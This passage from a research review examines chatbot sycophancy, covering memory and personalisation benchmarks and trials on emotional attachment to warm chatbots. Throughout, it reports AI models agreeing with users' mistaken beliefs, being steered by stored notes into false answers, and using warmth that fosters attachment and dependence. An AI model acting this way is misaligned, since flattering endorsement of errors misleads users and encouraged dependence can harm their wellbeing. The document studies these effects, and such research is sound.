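A better trial would recruit people in the middle of a real dispute and randomly assign them to discuss it with an ordinary chatbot, a neutral chatbot or a friend, or to write about it alone. Independent judges would hear both sides, so researchers could tell justified confidence from false confidence. A month later, the researchers would ask the other party whether anyone had apologised or the two had reconciled. The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups.

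If people who were in the wrong became more confident that they were right after using the ordinary chatbot than after writing alone, that would be good evidence that the chatbot's agreement reinforces beliefs. If talking to a friend raised their confidence at least as much, the harm would be real but familiar. If people who used the ordinary chatbot ended up closer to the judges' view, the fear that it reinforces mistaken beliefs would be largely wrong, at least for disputes of this kind.

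Spirals need a separate test because the model predicts that some users become nearly certain of the truth and others of a falsehood, which could leave the average unchanged. Researchers could study this safely with an invented question, such as which of two fictional fertilisers works better. Participants would discuss it over many sessions with an impartial bot, a truthful but selective one or an ordinary chatbot, and the main outcome would be the share who became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. If that share were 2% with one bot and 0.5% with another, about 900 people per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Having half of the participants compare notes with another person partway through would show whether outside contact stops the spiral.

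## Does personalisation make chatbots agree more?

In most of the experiments on belief, the chatbot had no information about the user at the start of each conversation. Many people now use a chatbot that stores information about them, and critics fear that it will pick up their opinions and repeat them back. This fear rests on three claims: stored information makes a model agree more, its agreement strengthens the user's beliefs, and together these effects harden real users' beliefs over time. A good deal of evidence now supports the first claim, nearly all of it from tests on models without live users. The experiments with agreeable chatbots gave mixed support to the second. The third is almost untested.

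### How a stored belief gets into an answer

A memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, stores them, retrieves some of them when the user returns, and inserts them into the model's input. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench* that many commercial assistants skip the retrieval step and put all the notes at the start of every new conversation.

The following example extends one from Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*:

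1. In March, a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. The chatbot replies that this is a myth.
2. The software saves the note "User's school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space" and leaves out the correction.
3. In June, the user asks, "Can the Great Wall be seen from space?"
4. The software finds the note, because it concerns the same subject, and places it above the question.
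5. The model answers that yes, as the user learned at school, the wall is visible.

The user's question was neutral, so nothing on the screen would suggest that the chatbot was agreeing with anyone. The problem can arise when extraction drops the correction, when retrieval fetches a note that is on topic but worthless as evidence, or when the model treats the note as a fact about the world rather than about the user. Until someone deletes the note, it can slant every later answer on the subject.

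Xiang and colleagues tested the last step separately by placing misleading notes of this kind before factual questions. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic errors rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

### Extracted notes compared with plain chat history

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems make a model agree with users more than giving it the old conversation does. The benchmark, MIST, has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. For each question, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expresses a misconception, or a moral rule that would excuse the wrong action. The researchers then asked the question with no earlier conversation, with the full conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that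 had answered correctly without context switched to the wrong answer the user favoured. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Context given to the model | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The rates without context are above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run. All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

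The effect on answers about science and medicine was small, however. The large effect on moral questions is harder to interpret, because a model might treat a stored moral rule as a request to answer according to the user's values. Such an answer would still be a poor one, because the researchers took these questions from a collection that leaves out controversial cases, but it differs from getting a medical fact wrong.

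Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction. With a minimal prompt, models gave way on 12.6% of moral questions when they received the conversation and 27.7% when they received the notes. Changing the wording around the same conversation to present it as a list of memories also raised the rate, from 12.6% to 21.4%.

What the notes leave out probably matters more than their length, since summaries of any length led to less sycophancy than notes did. Mem0 takes its notes mostly from the user's side of the conversation, and on moral questions its sycophancy rate was about the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which appears to keep some of the chatbot's replies, the rate was lower after criticism (15.7%) than after support (24.8%). When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the user's messages now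 contained the correction.

Stored information could also improve answers. When the user's view was correct, stored notes led a model to correct 72–87% of its initially wrong moral answers. Memory therefore makes models follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

Xiang and colleagues got a different result on extraction. On their factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory, 61.7% with the full conversation and 56–63% with seven memory systems. The full conversation therefore lowered accuracy nearly as much as extracted notes did. Users in their test mostly revealed familiarity, habits or past choices, so there may have been no corrections for the memory systems to leave out. If so, better extraction would help people whom a chatbot has already corrected, but not people whose mistaken belief went unchallenged in the earlier conversation.

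### Benchmarks built to make models fail

The most alarming figures come from PersistBench, in which Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models notes about a user and a question that called for an objective answer. On the 200 questions about sycophancy, the median failure rate was 97.8%. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%, and three models failed on all 200.

The researchers produced these figures with a search program that kept altering the notes and questions to find combinations that made models fail, then checked that the most effective ones worked on other models. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was bad, so a model with an independent 50% chance of failing each time would score 87.5%. For both reasons, a 98% failure rate doesn't mean that memory spoils 98% of answers. Pulipaka and colleagues regard the sycophancy questions as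 close to realistic use, but this method can only show that such failures exist and are easy to find. Their check with memory switched off is more informative. Failures fell substantially, so the notes caused many of them.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared models with and without memory in all their tests. They wrote 1,700 questions based on long conversations by 20 people, including 100 that contained a factual error related to the person's profile. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the error, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with memory, depending on which of four memory methods it used. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The systems often retrieved irrelevant notes. After adjusting for length, the models also gave remembered text more than twice as much attention (the internal weighting of different parts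 of the input) as the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but this result fits the fall in scores.

### Is it the profile or the length of the conversation?

Chatbots may flatter invented users more readily than real ones, whose conversations are mostly about coursework and recipes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, therefore collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They gave five models this material along with ten dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then counted the answers that did not suggest the writer was at fault.

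Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points, while adding the conversations themselves raised it by 12. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 33 and 2 points. Neither made a significant difference to GPT-5.1. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of its effect. For some models, unrelated conversations with no personal details also increased agreement, by as much as 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. Part of the apparent effect of personalisation may therefore come from longer inputs.

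*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities on a larger scale. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message contained a claim that a good answer should question or qualify. The team tested 14 models with different material placed before the message. The table shows how much each addition changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, which averaged roughly 22% with no added material.

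| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +7.0 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Matching profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Matching profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.5 |

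A profile increased agreement only if it fit the person, and it had the most effect immediately before the message. Length alone had no such effect. Personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from someone else, so a chatty, confiding exchange may make models more agreeable regardless of what it reveals about the user.

A matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so memory does not inevitably have this effect. These figures are the most useful for judging the size of the effect, because the researchers did not select the messages on which memory did most harm. However, they wrote every message to encourage agreement, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. None of these benchmarks tested the memory built into products such as ChatGPT, which developers do not make available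 for this kind of experiment.

### Warmer answers, but not always more agreement

A model can adapt its tone to a user without adapting its conclusions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured the two separately in nine models. They generated pairs of answers, one with a random personal profile in the prompt and one without, and had another model judge which answer showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

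| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Personalised answers were more comforting in both settings. But when users asked for advice, the personalised answer was usually the one that questioned their description of the problem. For example, if a user's profile mentions anxiety and they ask how to make a partner less distant, the answer might say that their anxiety is part of the difficulty. On moral questions, the profile did not change how models assigned blame.

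In debates, the result was the opposite. After a user simply agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the answer with a profile was more open to the user's position than the answer without one 70.4% of the time. Replacing the profile with neutral text removed the effect in the one model the researchers checked. Over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone did not make that model abandon its position significantly more often, but objections drawn from the user's supposed personal experience did.

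Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation strengthens whatever role the model is playing, so that it challenges users more as an adviser and accommodates them more as a peer. This is plausible, but they never gave a model the same question in both roles. The advice and debate tests differed in subject, wording and what the judge measured, and being open to an objection can be a good thing. A firmer conclusion is that a warmer tone is poor evidence that a chatbot's judgements have become less independent. Users could still mistake comfort for agreement.

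### What it costs to make memory less agreeable

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the most sycophantic of the memory systems they tested. They also checked how well each version remembered ordinary facts, using 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten very long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral questions | Correct on memory test |
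|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Chatbot's replies included in extraction | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries in place of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The warning was the least effective change and the only one that reduced recall. The other two have drawbacks that the memory test does not measure. The researchers included the chatbot's replies by labelling them as the user's, so the system sometimes recorded a misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The summaries had no procedure for updating old information, so contradictions would pile up over months of use. Even with summaries, the rate on moral questions was about twice the models' 6.1% rate with the full conversation.

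Other attempts involved a sharper trade-off between avoiding the harms of memory and keeping its benefits. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only notes that closely resembled the question. With a strict threshold, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%, which makes the memory almost useless. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, especially if the model had the full conversation, but performance on tasks that needed personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average.

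A more specific instruction did better in PersistBench. Telling models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts gave one of the best balances between safety and usefulness. A vegetarian could still get vegetarian recipes from such a system without getting a slanted answer about nutrition.

### Why trials with people have found so little

Trials that gave some users a chatbot with memory have found much weaker effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a chatbot memory for four weeks made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. In the experiments on following advice, personal details made little or no difference to what people did.

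In *Tailored to you*, a trial focused on personalisation, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's started afresh each day. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects differed between the session summaries and the questionnaire profile.

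These results are compatible with the benchmarks, which measured what models wrote when a stored belief was wrong and the question depended on it. The trials measured how people felt about a chatbot and what they did with its advice, in conversations where a wrong stored belief may rarely have been relevant. A user could like two chatbots equally even if one of them endorsed more mistakes.

The effects of small changes in a model's answers would also be very hard to detect in its users. Suppose that memory adds seven inappropriate agreements per 100 doubtful claims, as in the Meta study, and that each one makes the user four points more certain on a 100-point scale, which is about the effect the validating chatbot had in the experiments on political opinions. With one doubtful claim per conversation, the average user would become 0.28 points more certain each time. If certainty has a standard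 deviation of 25 points, the standardised effect size (*d*) is about 0.01, and a trial would need roughly 125,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

If people returned to the same belief in 20 conversations and the effects added up, the difference would be 5.6 points (*d* = 0.22), and a little over 300 people per group would be enough to detect it. The main unknown is whether the effects do add up. People might get used to the agreement and discount it, or each endorsement might be stored in the chatbot's memory and make the next one more likely.

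### Following beliefs with memory on and off

No study appears to have switched memory on for some users and off for others, then tracked whether their existing beliefs grew firmer. Jain and colleagues list the effect on political beliefs over time as a question for future work. The trial by Kirk and colleagues came close. It randomised memory among 2,028 people for four weeks and had some of them discuss British policy. It was large enough to detect an effect that built up as in the example above, but its main outcomes were the chatbot's appeal and users' attachment and well-being.

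A suitable trial would first ask people about several beliefs that matter to them, including some that experts could check. Researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups. Three groups would use the same model for two or three months and return to those subjects regularly. The chatbot would have no memory in the first group, an ordinary memory in the second, and a memory that also records corrections in the third. The fourth group would use no chatbot, to show how much beliefs harden without one. Researchers would measure certainty outside the chat, so that people were not just repeating the chatbot's last answer, and would also check whether mistaken beliefs had become more common.

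Researchers would also need to keep the conversations, with participants' consent, and have independent judges rate how often the model agreed when it should not have. If memory made the model agree more but did not make participants more certain, participants would be discounting the model's agreement, and the benchmarks would be measuring a fault that has little effect on users' beliefs. If participants also became more certain, but less so in the group where the model's memory recorded corrections, developers would have a strong reason to change what they store.

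## Does emotional support from a chatbot lead to dependence?

People who are upset often want comfort more than information, and a chatbot can offer comfort at any hour. Critics worry that some users will come to need this comfort even if it does them no good. Recent trials suggest that a warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached to it without improving their mental health. It is much less certain that this attachment becomes lasting dependence, because the longest trials ran for about a month and the people who seem most dependent chose to use chatbots heavily rather than being assigned to.

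### Five ways of handling a feeling

Suppose a woman's closest friend has not answered her messages for three days, and she feels hurt and anxious. She could respond in several ways, alone, with another person or with a chatbot:

- She could rethink the situation, which psychologists call reappraisal. A chatbot can quickly offer other explanations, such as a busy week or a broken phone. It can also offer a flattering one, that the friend is jealous, which feels better but may be false.
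- She could distract herself. A quiz or a chat about films gives a strong feeling time to fade, but if she does this every time, she never finds out what is wrong.
- She could vent. Putting the hurt into words may help her understand it, but a chatbot that agrees with every complaint gives her more reasons to be angry.
- She could seek reassurance by asking whether the friend still likes her. One kind answer may be enough. If the doubt returns an hour later and she asks again, the relief rewards her for asking, and she gets no practice at living with uncertainty.
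- She could ruminate, going over what the silence means without getting closer to a decision. A chatbot could interrupt this by suggesting that she phone, or prolong it by ending each reply with another question about her feelings.

Any of these might make her feel better for ten minutes, so her mood straight after a conversation is a poor guide to whether it helped. Human listeners also set limits that a chatbot may not. By the fifth request for reassurance, a sister would probably sound tired or tell her to ring the friend, while a chatbot can still answer patiently at the fiftieth.

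The large trials varied the chatbot's manner or the topic of conversation, so they can't show whether rethinking a problem with a chatbot works better than venting to one. A smaller experiment by Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues comes closer to testing this. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half used an AI for something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the conversation. The AI tended to be too positive, but this did not make people rate the real conversation worse.

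There is less reason for optimism about repeated reassurance. In the Reddit posts that Aghakhani and Rezapour studied, users were more often negative about it, but the posts can't show whether the chatbot prolonged the anxiety or anxious people asked for reassurance more often.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from two trials by Kirk and colleagues with a total of 3,534 British adults. The researchers varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in them. At the other extreme, the model is cold and formal.

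They did this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The team took about 15,900 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, and trained a further list of numbers, the vector *v*. Adding *v* to the model's internal numbers at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. If *h* is the original list, the steered model uses

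*h* + λ*v*,

where λ sets the strength. The researchers used five settings of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. In a calibration study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

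In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of the five versions, to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

Changing λ affected the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from the model agreeing with users rather than from its warmth.

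### Enjoyment fell while attachment grew

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep wanting to play long after they stop enjoying it.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout. A developer who judged the warm versions by first impressions would have overestimated how much people would enjoy them a month later.

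Participants did not come to want the chatbot less. Each Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. This rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with greater warmth, and was six points higher with warm versions than with cold ones. Meanwhile, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. By the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing emotions raised that intention by 7.5 points and made people rely on the chatbot more.

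Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were highest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Commercial chatbots were therefore moving towards the level at which people became most attached.

Some of the rise in separation distress may have little to do with AI. The rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour, and it happened with the cold versions too. But the routine and pay don't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, because they were the same for everyone.

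The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-session trial. This comparison is not randomised, because the two groups were in separate studies.

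Saying goodbye was an ambiguous sign of affection. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm versions, but they said it to the coldest version often enough that warm and cold did not differ significantly overall. They may have been polite, curious or hoping for a kinder ending. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

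### One more person in 23

Averages could hide a minority who were becoming dependent, so the researchers estimated two trends for each person, one for liking the chatbot and one for separation distress.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% of people who liked the chatbot less but missed it more as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person fell into this group, which implies an increase from roughly 21% to 25%. Discussing emotions instead of politics had an effect of the same size. Among people who discussed emotions with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version, an increase from roughly 18% to 27%.

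This profile falls far short of what people usually mean by dependence. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count. Warm versions also started with higher ratings, which left more room to fall, and people still found them more engaging than cold ones at the end. It also isn't necessarily unhealthy to feel less excited by something and miss it more, as many people would with a good colleague. It is more worrying that people felt less understood by the chatbot as they grew more attached to it, because both feelings normally rise as a friendship deepens.

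Any such effect might not be limited to companion apps. In the previous year, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support, and most of them had used general assistants. The trial can't show whether the extra cases would have faded or become severe after the fourth week.

### Better moods, but no better health

Right after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, though this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The confidence intervals ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, which rules out a sizeable average benefit or harm from a month of extra warmth.

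People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the single-session trial, they found that emotional health had improved among people who talked about politics and had not changed among those who talked about their feelings. If that comparison is fair, emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. Daily conversations about politics may have served as a distraction, although the researchers did not test this.

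Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference. People noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. People whose chatbot had a memory saw it as slightly more like a friend (by three points) and more conscious (by 4.5), but memory did not affect most measures of attachment or any measure of health. This may be because people thought the warm versions were tailoring replies to them even without a memory.

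### The MIT and OpenAI trial and its revision

The trial by MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. It also assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as whether remote work is productive) or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

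The conclusions changed between versions. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with MIT, linked voice use to better well-being when it was brief but worse outcomes when it was prolonged and daily. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. Some press coverage was less careful, such as the Vice headline "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", which is listed in MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*.

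In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. They still find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it.

The early results on voice may have come partly from a statistical adjustment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, describes voice users as better off "when controlling for usage duration". Participants chose how long to chat after the researchers had assigned them a version, and adjusting for such a choice can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose that lonely people chat for 20 minutes a day with either version, while contented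 people chat for five minutes by text but 20 by voice because they enjoy it more. Among those who chat for 20 minutes, everyone in the text group is lonely, but the voice group includes contented people. Voice would seem to protect people from loneliness even though it had no effect.

A chatbot's form may still matter despite the revised result. If the groups using the three forms were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

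### Emotional use is concentrated in a few people

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They used software, with no human readers, to check more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The analysis covered conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as those among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

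Most conversations contained no emotional signs. Even among heavy users, only a small group showed them in a large share of their conversations, and these users were significantly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face.

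Comparing this analysis with the trial suggests how much selection can affect results. In a preliminary check of about 399,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, the text users' messages showed more emotion on average. The two studies counted somewhat differently, but the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, rather than that voice makes people emotional.

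The same problem affects the link between heavy use and dependence, which appeared in both studies. The concentration of emotional use also limits what the trial could detect. If a chatbot made only one user in 50 seriously dependent, a trial of 981 people would contain about 20 such users, spread over nine combinations of chatbot and topic.

### Loneliness over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) report the original results of the 12-month study of 2,149 people in which loneliness and social chatbot use each predicted the other. Every four months, they asked adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia how often they used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% did so at any given time.

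Chatbot use predicted later loneliness only when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn thinks the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image that a chatbot is unlikely to change. The result on the single question may also have been due to chance, and the researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

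The researchers also asked about events such as break-ups and moving house, which might have explained the link between chatbot use and loneliness (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). A break-up made people feel less connected but did not lead them to use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't account for the link. Smaller changes the surveys didn't cover, such as a falling-out at work, still could. Only 979 people answered all four surveys.

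Users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, are more likely to form a bond. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of these users, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and used them more for companionship and personal disclosure. Among the 331 who were still users, the number who described their relationship with a chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

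Attachment often lasted, but a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up survey (108 people) had given up Character.AI. Heavy use at the start was not directly linked to lower well-being a year later. Early use did predict later use, which went with lower well-being, but this indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of early use. Later use also went with less in-person time with other people. The researchers measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. They also lost 63% of the original participants, who may have included both people who had happily moved on and those doing worst.

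Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* uses Reddit posts to try to approximate an experiment. It reports that posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, though, users often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. A comparison group that did not have the same troubles at the time would look healthier even if Replika had no effect.

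### Three weeks with Replika, two weeks without AI

Two trials compared using a chatbot with doing something else or going without. In the first, by Guingrich and Graziano, people who chatted with Replika for three weeks fared no differently overall from people who played word games. The researchers had also predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

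This is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion chatbot becomes dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because the participants were assigned Replika and paid to use it. A habit of playing word games with a chatbot also differs from needing it for comfort.

For the second trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

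Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group banned from ChatGPT for two weeks, and that group saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. These effects are small, but surprising because 84.4% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The fall in loneliness is therefore better evidence about ChatGPT use replacing contact with people than about the effects of emotional support.

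In the trial, people who went two weeks without ChatGPT showed no significant change in emotional state, which suggests that typical users do not rely on it to keep their feelings under control. Afterwards they reported using AI less than the other group did, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

That result is only partly reassuring, because everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who could not bear to lose their chatbot would probably have refused. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (25.7%) than the two-week group (14.1%), perhaps because their bonus was $5.71 rather than $80. If those who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. But 19% of those who finished the trial in the two-week group had used AI during the ban,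 which would make the effect look smaller.

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes take a chatbot away without asking users, or change it so much that users feel they have lost it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that De Freitas and colleagues studied two such changes through 54,861 Reddit posts. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

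| | Negative posts in the 30 days before | Negative posts in the 30 days after | Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Some of this was ordinary annoyance at a worse product, but posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health figures come from counting words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people also use loosely, and nobody assessed the users clinically.

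Because the companies chose the dates, users' moods can't easily explain why so many became upset at once. The updates almost certainly caused distress among people who posted. Their distress shows that people can become attached enough to a chatbot to be hurt when it changes, even one that OpenAI did not market as a companion. It doesn't show how common such attachment is, since upset users are more likely to post, or whether the chatbot had made these users less able to cope. People grieve when a friend moves abroad, even if the friendship did them no harm. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions.

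### Which designs separate cause from selection

A trial can establish only the effects of what the researchers assigned, but in several of these studies the most alarming result concerns something participants chose.

| Study | What the researchers or a company decided | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Whether to say goodbye |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, type of conversation | How long to use ChatGPT |
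| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | How humanlike Replika seemed |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day or 14 days without AI | What to do with the time |
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | Chatbot use |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Chatbot use |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Date and content of an update | Prior attachment, whether to post |

A chatbot's warmth causes some attachment, at least for a month. The evidence that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence is weaker, because people chose how much to use the chatbot.

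### A trial that takes the comfort away

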